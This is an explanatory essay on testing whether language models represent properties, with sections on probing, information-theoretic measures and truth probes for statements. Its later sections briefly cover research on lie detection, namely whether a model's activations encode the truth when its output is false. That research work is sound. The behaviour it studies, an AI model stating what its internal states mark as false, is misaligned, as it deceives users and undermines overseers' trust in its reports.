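# Information, Use and Misrepresentation as Tests for Representation in Language Models

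## What the three tests are meant to show

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the word "representation" to mean a state inside a system that stands for something else. For instance, certain cells in a rat's brain fire in patterns that stand for where the rat is. Martínez notes in *Mental Representation* (2025) that scientists posit such states because they help explain how a person, an animal or an artificial system accomplishes a task. Researchers now also say that large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, represent such things as the grammar of a sentence, the gender of a person in a story or the truth of a statement.

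In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned three conditions that philosophers widely place on representation into tests that researchers can run on the inside of a neural network. To represent a property, the network's internal state must carry information about it, the network must use that information, and the state must be able to get the property wrong.

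### How a language model turns text into numbers

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "The cat sat on the", a transformer assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), such as a high probability to "mat" and a very low one to "the". *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) describes the steps in between. The model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. At this point, the list for "cat" contains no information about the preceding word, "The". The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates the list at each position using the lists at that position and earlier ones, so the list for "sat" can include the fact that "cat" is its subject. A small network then refines each list further. After the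 last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token. To produce a longer text, software picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

A language model's weights are the fixed settings that govern how each layer transforms its input. Engineers set them by training the model. They feed it existing text, compare its predictions with the token that comes next, and adjust the weights to make the right token more probable. Further training, called fine-tuning, can adapt the model to a particular job, such as giving answers that people rate highly. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and token position, and unlike the weights, it changes with each input. In a transformer, the most useful place to look for activations is the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each position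 that every layer takes its input from and adds its output to.

A model's activations are unlabeled numbers, so an engineer can print out all of them without knowing which, if any, have to do with grammar or truth. Researchers have two main tools for finding out. A probe is a small classifier that they train to predict some property of the input from the activations alone. In an intervention, they change an activation partway through the computation, let the remaining layers run on the changed numbers, and look at what happens to the output.

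Goldstein and Levinstein explain both tools with Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. The model learned to assign high probability to legal moves. Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. This result suggests that the model represents the board, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the probe may instead be computing the board itself. The activations may merely preserve the list of moves, and the probe may have learned enough of the rules during its own training to derive the board from that list.

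An intervention can help distinguish the two possibilities. To simplify, suppose that the first number in some activation is 1 when a particular square is black, 0 when it is blank and −1 when it is white. A researcher can feed in a game where the square is black, change the 1 to −1, and check whether the model now favours moves that would be legal with a white piece there. If it does, the model's computation depends on that number as one would expect if the number recorded the state of the square.

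### Why correlation is too cheap

Smoke carries information about fire because smoke makes fire more probable. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls this correlational information, meaning that the state of one thing changes the probability that another thing is in some state. He thinks it is probably part of what makes something a representation. It can't be enough on its own, because it is too common. Smoke from a window also correlates with heat, the arrival of fire engines and a later insurance claim, and it would be odd to conclude that the smoke represents all of them.

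Picking the strongest correlation doesn't help identify what a state represents. A brain state usually correlates most strongly with the brain states just before and after it, yet the states that interest psychologists are often about things in the outside world. An animal may also rely on a sign that is only weakly correlated with predators, because missing a predator can be fatal. And "an eagle or a crow" is always at least as probable as "an eagle", so a rule that favours the more probable condition will favour ever longer lists of alternatives.

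Large neural networks make the trouble worse, because a researcher with enough activations to search through should expect to find something that tracks almost any property. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) cites a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a target property grows as models get larger. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this growth in a well-known body of evidence that different models come to organise their data in similar ways, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

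Harding observes that machine learning researchers often use "representation" even more loosely, as a synonym for "intermediate activation", so that any internal state of a network counts as one. This usage is harmless as shorthand, and Landau and Keren defend it as productive for engineering, but it doesn't explain much. In Harding's invented example, GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, is given a sentence in which a doctor told a patient "she was unwell", and it identifies the patient as the unwell one. When the pronoun is "he", it identifies the doctor. A natural hypothesis is that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male. If every activation is a representation no matter what it does, finding representations doesn't help us decide whether that hypothesis is right. Harding wants the sense of the word that supports the counterfactual that the system would have failed at the task if it had not represented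 the property.

### What happens downstream

One influential way to narrow the possibilities is to look at what comes after a state as well as what comes before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* defines teleological theories as those on which what a mental representation is about depends at least partly on functions, such as the function of the system that uses it. Ruth Millikan, whose 1984 book is a founding text of this approach, used a notion of function that she called proper function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its proper function because pumping by earlier hearts led to there being more hearts. As Millikan stressed in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), an item's proper function depends on history and not just on what the item can do now. An item can therefore have a proper function that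 it is unable to perform.

Millikan then distinguishes the producer of a representation from its consumer, the part of the system that takes the representation as input and acts on it. In the standard example, a honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and other bees fly in the direction and for the distance that correspond to the dance. Two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. The bees that fly out are the consumers, and they need only react to the dance, not interpret it. On Millikan's view, the dance's meaning is the condition under which that reaction led past bees to nectar and so helped their colonies survive. David Papineau, in *Teleosemantics* (2016), treats the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in the same way. Vervets run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call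 is true when the response would be appropriate to the monkey's survival, so the calls are about leopards, eagles and snakes respectively.

Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics still ties content to success but relies less on evolution, which matters if the theory is to apply to trained networks. It starts from the task function, an outcome that a system produces robustly (from a range of starting points and despite disturbances) and that some process has stabilised. The process may be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival. Shea also allows for outcomes that somebody designed the system to produce.

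Shea then requires the correlation to be exploitable, which means roughly that it holds across some range of cases for a single underlying reason. In his example, a shade of green marks harmful bacteria on meat and also happens to mark a toxin in leaves. Someone who falls ill from green meat and then avoids green leaves escapes the toxin only by luck. The correlation must also help explain how the system performs its task function, without relying on a further correlation. Shea calls such correlations unmediated explanatory information, and holds that a component carrying this information about a condition represents that condition.

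Shea illustrates the idea with a toy machine that rolls along a line and stops when it reaches a charging point. One internal register varies with the machine's position, and a second holds a value that corresponds to the charger's location. The machine subtracts the first from the second, and the difference drives its wheels. If light falls on the workbench from one side, the first register also correlates with brightness. Both correlations are real, but the one with position directly explains how the subtraction gets the machine to its charger. The one with brightness explains it only given the extra fact that brightness varies with position. So the first register represents position. Shea accepts, though, that there is no fact of the matter about whether the second register represents the location of a charger or the location of something worth reaching.

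Millikan and Shea disagree on several points, but both hold that a state's content depends on how it contributes to something the system succeeds in doing. For Millikan, the conditions for the consumer's success determine that content, and she resists Shea's requirement that the state also correlate with what it represents. Shea's account does not need an identifiable consumer, partly because brains seldom contain one.

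### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

Representations can explain failures as well as successes, but only if they can be wrong. A man misses his train because he thought it was not yet eight o'clock. If noise corrupts the toy machine's position register, the machine stops short of the charger because the register misrepresented its position.

Correlation alone leaves no room for error, for a reason the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous. Suppose a state in a person's head usually occurs when a dog is in view, and one evening a horse in bad light triggers it. The state correlates better with "a dog, or a horse in bad light" than with dogs alone. If that is its content, the state was accurate, even though the person seems to have mistaken a horse for a dog. Every other apparent mistake can be added to the content in the same way, so the state never misrepresents anything. Philosophers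 call this the disjunction problem. Theories based on function answer it by saying that the state is about dogs because its connection with dogs explains the successes that established it. A horse that triggers the state later doesn't change that history.

### Harding's setting

Harding puts these ideas into a form that suits neural networks. A system $S$ performs a task $D$. The task is a finite set of inputs together with a goodness measure, a score by which some outputs count as better than others. For an input $s$ the system gives an output $S(s)$, and it does so in two stages. An upstream part, the encoder $S_{Enc}$, turns the input into an activation $h(s)$, a list of $d$ real numbers. A downstream part, the decoder $S_{Dec}$, turns the activation into the output:

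$$h(s) = S_{Enc}(s), \qquad S(s) = S_{Dec}(h(s)).$$

In a transformer, $h(s)$ could be the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position. The encoder is then the layers below that point, and the decoder is the layers above it. The decoder corresponds roughly to the foraging bees in Millikan's example.

The property under investigation, $Z$, is a finite set of labels such as noun, verb and adjective. Every input $s$ has a true label distribution $p_Z(s)$, which gives the probability of each label. When the right label is clear, it has probability 1 and the others have probability 0.

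Harding also distinguishes a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is whatever does the representing, here the numbers that later layers operate on, and the content is what those numbers are about. She takes the vehicle to be the whole pattern of activations across the task, $h(D)$, meaning the set of all $h(s)$ for $s$ in $D$. A single activation is informative only to someone who knows how other activations go with other inputs, just as someone who has never watched bees could not interpret a single dance.

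The pattern $h(D)$ represents $Z$, she proposes, if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the pattern bears information about $Z$.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task $D$.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation $h(s)$ to misrepresent $Z$ for some input $s$ in the task.

The three tests draw on Shea's work. The information test corresponds to his correlational information, the use test is a step towards explaining how the system performs its task, and the misrepresentation test ensures that error is possible. The formal versions of the tests are more technical and rely on probes and carefully restricted edits to activations.

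Harding presents the three tests as building blocks, not as a new theory of representation. She declines to call them necessary and sufficient conditions, because philosophers with different theories will want to fill in the details differently, but she allows that language model researchers could in practice treat them as crudely necessary and sufficient. She stipulates the task $D$ instead of deriving it from the system's history, so a pattern represents a property relative to a task that the investigator has picked. The tests concern representation by parts of a system, which is a separate matter from whether a whole model believes anything.

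Her main example concerns BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Suppose engineers fine-tune it to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. That would explain the error, since the sentence would be ungrammatical if "danced" and "waltzes" were both verbs with nothing joining them.

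For the suggestion to be true, BERT's activations would have to carry information about parts of speech across the sentences in the task, and the later layers would have to use that information in judging grammar. The activation for this sentence would also have to encode "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could check this last condition by editing the activation to encode "waltzes" as a noun, without changing anything else, and seeing whether BERT then gives a higher probability to "grammatical". An activation pattern with no information about parts of speech could not misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb, because it would not represent parts of speech at all.

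### Truth as the property

Let the inputs now be statements and $Z$ have two labels, true and false. The true label distribution puts all its probability on the label true for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and on the label false for "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

The choice of task matters because, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, training does not directly push a language model to represent the truth. It pushes the model towards plausible or pleasing continuations. When a liar is speaking in a novel, the best prediction of the next few words may well be false. Truth is more clearly relevant if the task is to answer whether each statement is true, and success is measured by the probability the model gives to the right answer.

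The information test would then check whether a probe can use the activations alone to distinguish true from false statements that were not in its training data. A good score would not show that the probe had detected truth, because true statements probably differ from false ones in other ways too, such as how often people write them down, and the probe could be detecting one of those differences.

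For the use test, a researcher would remove from the activation the information that separates true from false and leave the rest intact, including the topic and the grammar. If the later layers had been using that information, the model's answers on the task should drift towards fifty-fifty. Garbled text would suggest that the edit had damaged something else.

The misrepresentation test starts from a mistake, such as the model answering that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The researcher shifts the activation for that statement towards false, again disturbing as little else as possible, and runs the remaining layers. If the model now gives the right answer, that is evidence that the activation had misrepresented a false statement as true. If the answer doesn't change, later layers may have turned a correct activation into a wrong answer.

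## Testing for information with probes

Information is the easiest of Harding's three criteria to turn into an experiment, since a researcher only has to train a probe and score it on inputs left out of its training. Converting the score into bits of information takes a few lines of algebra. It is much harder to tell whether a good score reflects something about the network or only the probe's ability.

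Researchers have argued about this for most of probing's history. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers to find grammatical and semantic properties in word vectors. By 2016 others were probing the hidden layers of translation systems and image-recognition networks. The main proposals for interpreting a probe's score date from 2019 to 2021, and their test cases were models that are now small and old, such as BERT and ELMo. (ELMo is a 2018 language model with one layer of word embeddings, which ignore context, and two further layers that take context into account.)

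### From a probe's loss to bits of information

The entropy $H(Z)$ of a property is the uncertainty about its label before anyone looks at an activation. If half the statements in a task are true, the entropy of truth is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid h)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Mutual information is the difference between them:

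$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h).$$

Harding starts from the idea that a pattern of activations carries information about $Z$ when this quantity is high enough. Counting labels gives a good estimate of $H(Z)$, but $H(Z \mid h)$ is hard to estimate because it depends on the true probability $p(z \mid h)$ of each label given each activation, which is unknown.

A probe $g$ supplies a guess at them, $g(z \mid h)$. Engineers train it to minimise its cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that it gave to the correct label. A probe that was certain of the right label loses nothing. If it gave that label a probability of one half, it loses 1 bit, and if it gave it one tenth, it loses 3.3 bits. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show how the expected loss splits in two:

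$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 g(Z \mid h)\right] = H(Z \mid h) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(Z \mid h)}{g(Z \mid h)}\right].$$

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The expected loss is therefore never smaller than $H(Z \mid h)$, and subtracting it from $H(Z)$ gives a lower bound on the information:

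$$I(Z;h) \geq H(Z) - \text{expected loss}.$$

Harding considers the information criterion met when a researcher can find a successful probe, meaning one whose average loss on held-out inputs is below some threshold.

Take a balanced set of true and false statements, with $H(Z) = 1$ bit. Suppose a probe always gives 90% probability to one label, and that label is right 90% of the time. Its expected loss is

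$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about truth.

This probe is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, and the size of the bound depends on that. A probe that is also right 90% of the time but always 99% confident has an average loss of about 0.68 bits, because its loss on each mistake is 6.6 bits. The bound then guarantees only 0.32 bits of information. With the same accuracy and 99.9% confidence, the guarantee falls to 0.002 bits.

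The threshold for success must also depend on the mix of labels. If 95% of the statements are true, $H(Z)$ is only 0.29 bits. A probe that ignores the activation and always gives "true" a probability of 95% has a loss of 0.29 bits, which is lower than 0.47 but guarantees no information.

A high loss doesn't prove that information is missing, since the probe may be badly trained or have the wrong structure. The loss has to come from held-out inputs, because a probe can reach almost zero loss on its training data by memorising the labels.

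### What a single activation carries

Mutual information belongs to the whole pattern of activations. Harding points out that for one activation on its own it is trivially zero, since a variable that always takes the same value can't reduce anyone's uncertainty. To say what the activation for a particular statement carries, we first have to fix a way of decoding the pattern, which means choosing a successful probe $g$. Harding then measures the information in $h(s)$ relative to that probe by the negative entropy of the probe's prediction:

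$$-H(g(h(s))).$$

With two labels, the measure ranges from −1, when the probe gives each label a probability of 50%, to 0, when it gives one label a probability of 100%. If the probe gives one label a probability of 90%, the measure is −0.47.

The score does not depend on whether the prediction is correct. If the probe gives "true" a probability of 90% for "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the activation scores −0.47, the same as if the probe had given 90% to "false". *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out a different measure, pointwise usable information, which does depend on correctness. It compares the probability that a predictor gives to the correct label with and without the input, and it is negative when the input lowers that probability. The Sydney activation would score about −2.3 bits, because it lowers the probability of the correct label from 50% to 10%. Harding needs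 a measure that does not depend on correctness, because her test for use removes the information from an activation whether or not that information is accurate.

### Why a strong probe proves little

The bound on mutual information is sound, but mutual information is far too easy to find. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard conditions, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token of a decoder-only transformer, the kind of model behind chatbots. These conditions are random initial weights, smooth components and a finite number of ordinary training steps. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two words identical embeddings.

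Their experiments are consistent with the proof. In about five billion comparisons between pairs of real prompts, they found no two prompts with the same last-token activation. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from one layer's activations at all the prompt's positions. It tries candidate tokens one position at a time until the activation matches. It recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) puts it, the activations determine the input, and the only difficulty is computing it efficiently.

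This is a problem for the information test. If the wording of a statement determines whether it is true, so does the last-token activation, and $I(Z;h)$ is the full 1 bit. The theorem also applies to an untrained network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about Australia, yet its activations carry as much mutual information about the truth of "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as a trained model's.

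A large enough probe trained on enough labelled examples could exploit this by identifying each sentence and learning the labels itself, as the Othello-GPT probe might have learned to compute the board from the list of moves.

Pimentel and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about BERT in 2020, by assuming that no two of its activations are the same. They argued that, in terms of mutual information, a probe that learns the task is no different from one that finds linguistic structure, so researchers should use the most accurate probe available because it gives the tightest bound on mutual information. But they conceded that a perfect probe would then reveal facts about language and none about the activations.

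Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues also show how loose the bound can be in practice. They compared BERT with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. BERT's activations identify the word, so they must contain at least as much information as the word's fastText vector. Yet the estimates were higher for BERT in only five languages, and in Turkish BERT's was 4.2% lower. The shortfall arose because the probes had not learned to extract all the information in BERT's activations. The researchers concluded that the field needed a rigorous account of how easy information is to extract.

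### Control tasks and description length

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to organise its activations around such tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

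On ELMo's first contextual layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags but 92.8% on the control task's random tags, which reduced its selectivity to 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of tagging accuracy.

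Selectivity can also change which activations look best. A linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second contextual layer. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

There are good objections to the method. Pimentel and colleagues asked why anyone should penalise memorisation, when learning a language involves so much of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where the control task seemed to give the wrong result. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on that task, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper traced the conflict to the assumption that activations cannot encode random labels. If an activation identifies a word, it also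 determines the random label the researcher gave that word.

A further problem with testing for truth is that, as Belinkov notes, it is unclear how to extend control tasks to properties of whole sentences. Words recur, so a probe that memorises a word's random tag can use it on new text. But if each statement appears only once, a probe cannot use random labels on the training statements to predict the labels of held-out ones, so every probe will score about 50% on the control task, however powerful it is.

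Pimentel and colleagues proposed comparing the activation with a reduced version of it, such as one that keeps the word and discards the context. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), Zhu and Rudzicz found that this criterion and selectivity are almost equivalent in theory and in experiments.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead penalize a probe for its complexity. In their setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. An accurate probe lets her compress the labels, but Bob also needs the probe, and a complicated probe takes more bits to send.

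One version of the method adds the number of bits needed to send the probe's weights to the number needed to send the compressed labels. In another, Alice doesn't send the weights. She sends a first batch of labels uncompressed, she and Bob train identical probes on it, and she uses her probe to compress the next batch. They retrain after each batch. Suppose there are 1,000 balanced statements, and a probe is useless until it has seen 100 labels but calibrated and 90% accurate afterwards. The total is then about 100 + 900 × 0.47 = 520 bits. If the probe needs 500 labels to get that good, the total is about 735 bits, even though its final accuracy is the same.

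Voita and Titov tried this on ELMo's embedding layer, where their ordinary probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Describing the random tags took 267 kilobits, compared with 163 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs on that layer, comparing accuracies gave the wrong result in eight, while comparing description lengths gave the right result in all ten.

Description length measures how strong and simple a regularity is, including how few examples reveal it. This is useful for comparing layers, but it doesn't quite match Harding's criterion, which depends on whether the later layers of a finished network could extract the property using the kinds of operation they perform. Those layers don't have to learn the property from labelled examples.

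### Usable information and conditional probing

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build such limits into the definition of information. They pick a class $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes, and replace conditional entropy with the lowest expected loss that any member of the class can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 g(Z \mid h)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h).$$

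Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ is the lowest loss that the class can achieve without seeing the activation. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a narrower class, it can be much lower. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, but a reader who can't break the code can learn almost nothing about the topic from it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, even though no computation can increase mutual information.

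For example, suppose a network's activation contains just two numbers, each either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a statement is true exactly when they match. The mutual information between the activation and the statement's truth is 1 bit, but the linearly usable information is zero, because no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than one that always predicts a 50% chance that the statement is true. If a later layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A linear probe can then extract the full bit because the network has already computed whether the numbers match.

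Under this definition, if the probe was linear, the earlier figure of 0.53 bits is a lower bound on the linearly usable information, which may be well below the full bit. A random network no longer passes the test automatically. However, the result depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, treat this choice as a hypothesis about the form in which the network encodes the property.

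Hewitt and colleagues tried to fix how researchers compare activations with a baseline, such as context-free word embeddings. Researchers usually probed each separately and subtracted the scores. But an activation might encode parts of speech only for ambiguous words like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Because most words are not ambiguous, the embeddings would score much higher, and subtracting the scores would make it seem that the activation added no information.

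In conditional probing, one probe receives the baseline $B$ alone and another receives the baseline together with the activation. The improvement estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid B, h),$$

the usable information that the activation adds to the baseline. On coarse part-of-speech tags, subtraction had given ELMo's two contextual layers 0.20 and 0.16 bits. Conditional probing gave them 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss in the second layer concerned information that the embeddings already provided. In RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, part-of-speech information that was absent from the embeddings survived into much deeper layers than earlier probing had suggested.

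This seems the most promising remedy when probing for truth, since the probe may have found something that is only correlated with truth. A researcher could use the statement's topic, or the probability the model assigns to its wording, as the baseline and check whether the activations add any information about truth. This check only rules out the alternatives included in the baseline.

### Stand-ins and locators

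According to Harding, how simple a probe should be depends on what it is for, and researchers have used probes for two different purposes.

A probe can serve as a proxy for how later layers could decode the property. A transformer's later layers have no component labelled as the decoder, so Harding considers a set of plausible proxies, written $\mathcal{G}_{Z,S_{Dec}}$. Which probes belong to the set depends on what the decoder $S_{Dec}$ can do. For example, if the decoder were linear, all its proxies should be linear too. Harding suggests choosing the simplest probes that reach a given level of success, but leaves a full account of membership open.

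On this reading, a control task removes probes that memorise labels from the set, on the assumption that later layers don't decode the property that way. That assumption is plausible for parts of speech but less so for facts, since a model can hardly work out the capital of Australia from general rules.

Probes can also help researchers decide which layers to study. A powerful probe may succeed at almost every layer, so it doesn't narrow the choice. Restricted probes often succeed only in a run of intermediate layers, where the property is easier to extract. Those layers are sensible places to try the more demanding interventions that the other two tests require.

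A probe that is good for locating a property can be a poor proxy for how later layers decode it. Someone might use a very simple linear probe to choose a layer while believing that the later layers decode the property non-linearly. If that probe fails at every layer, it hasn't located the property, but the later layers may still be able to decode it. One successful probe is enough for the information criterion. The tests for use and misrepresentation need the whole set of proxies, because Harding defines the edits in those tests by their effect on every plausible way of decoding the activation.

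### Predicting activations from properties

All these methods predict a property from the activations. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) do the reverse. Their encoding probe uses a form of linear regression to predict the activations from a list of known properties of the input. To measure what one group of properties contributes beyond the others, they remove that group, refit the probe, and record how much more of the variation in the activations it leaves unexplained.

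The encoding probe puts different properties on a common scale, which ordinary probing cannot do. In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These accuracies don't show which property contributes more to the activations, because the two tasks differ in difficulty. With the encoding probe, speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity did.

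The two kinds of probe disagreed most after further training. Shen and colleagues tuned one version of wav2vec2 to recognise speakers. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from its top layers with above-baseline accuracy, but removing speech sounds from the encoding probe's inputs hardly affected its predictions. Almost all the variation in those layers was related to the speaker. In BERT, vocabulary and syntax each contributed independently to the encoding probe's predictions, though vocabulary contributed more. Syntax's independent contribution counts against the suspicion that probes for syntax detect only which words are present.

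Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. The regression can miss non-linear relationships, the results depend on which properties the researchers list, and a group described by many numbers has an advantage over one described by few. Truth would be at a disadvantage because it is a single yes-or-no label measured against everything else about a sentence. A clear truth direction might account for very little of the variation in the activations, yet later layers could still be sensitive to it.

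## Do truth probes pass the information test?

Since 2022, researchers have trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, and the probes do much better than chance on statements outside their training data. That is nearly enough to meet Harding's information criterion, but it is hard to tell whether the probes detect truth or only something correlated with it.

### Two early methods

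Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a language model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true, because this helps it predict what comes next. For example, the text after "The sun orbits the Earth" may well describe this as an old misconception, while the text after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to the other planets.

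To look for this record, they compiled 6,084 statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they started from a table and made false statements by swapping in a value from another row, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They ran the statements through two models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA 2-7b, and trained a small neural network to predict from the activations at a given layer whether each statement was true. Each time, they trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so memorising facts about cities could not help it with animals.

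Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT and 83% for LLaMA 2. Accuracy varied a good deal by topic. With OPT, it was 81% on cities and 61% on animals. The same kind of network trained on BERT's activations reached 54%, which suggests that no simple cue in the wording revealed the answers. OPT itself was also about 54% accurate when prompted with a few labelled examples. If a probe's confidence always matched its accuracy, 71% accuracy would guarantee 0.13 bits of information about truth, and 83% would guarantee 0.34 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit.

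In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already tried to find truth without labels. They expected human labels to become less useful as models took on questions whose answers people find hard to check. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

For each yes-no question, they write one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", and record the model's activation for each. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there. A linear probe then turns the two activations into probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training minimises

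$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, because a probe could otherwise minimise the first by always giving 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets and six models. They left out one model that had been trained on most of the datasets, and on the other five CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a linear probe with access to labels reached 83.7%. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model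 went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result comes from only one model, but it suggests that activations can carry the right answer when the output is wrong.

However, the CCS loss does not refer to truth. Any property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair would satisfy it perfectly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, "Yes" versus "No", but the next most prominent difference may not be the model's knowledge either.

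### What negation revealed

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, retested both methods and reported that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. (The model was LLaMA 30b, according to a shorter version, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.) One problem was negation. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that Azaria and Mitchell's data contained claims like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, adding negations cut the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Accuracy fell even when Levinstein and Herrmann had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

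In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler worked out what had gone wrong. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in activation space, and if the probe separates true statements from false ones, researchers such as Marks and Tegmark call that direction a truth direction. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), Bürger and colleagues showed that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements combines two components. One follows truth in general, and the other depends on both truth and polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

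A simplified version of the algebra shows why this matters. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that one direction in the activations varies with $t$ and another with the product $tp$. For affirmative statements the two are equal, so a probe can use either, or both. A probe that gives them equal weight computes

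$$t + tp = \begin{cases} 2t & \text{for affirmative statements,} \\ 0 & \text{for negated statements.} \end{cases}$$

It separates true from false affirmative statements perfectly and can only guess about negated ones.

The remedy is to train on both kinds of statement, so that $t$ and $tp$ no longer have the same labels. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes TTPD, the probe that Bürger and colleagues built on this idea. TTPD finds a plane in activation space with one axis for truth and another for polarity. This lets it distinguish the false affirmative statement "Paris is in Germany" from the true negated statement "Paris is not in Germany".

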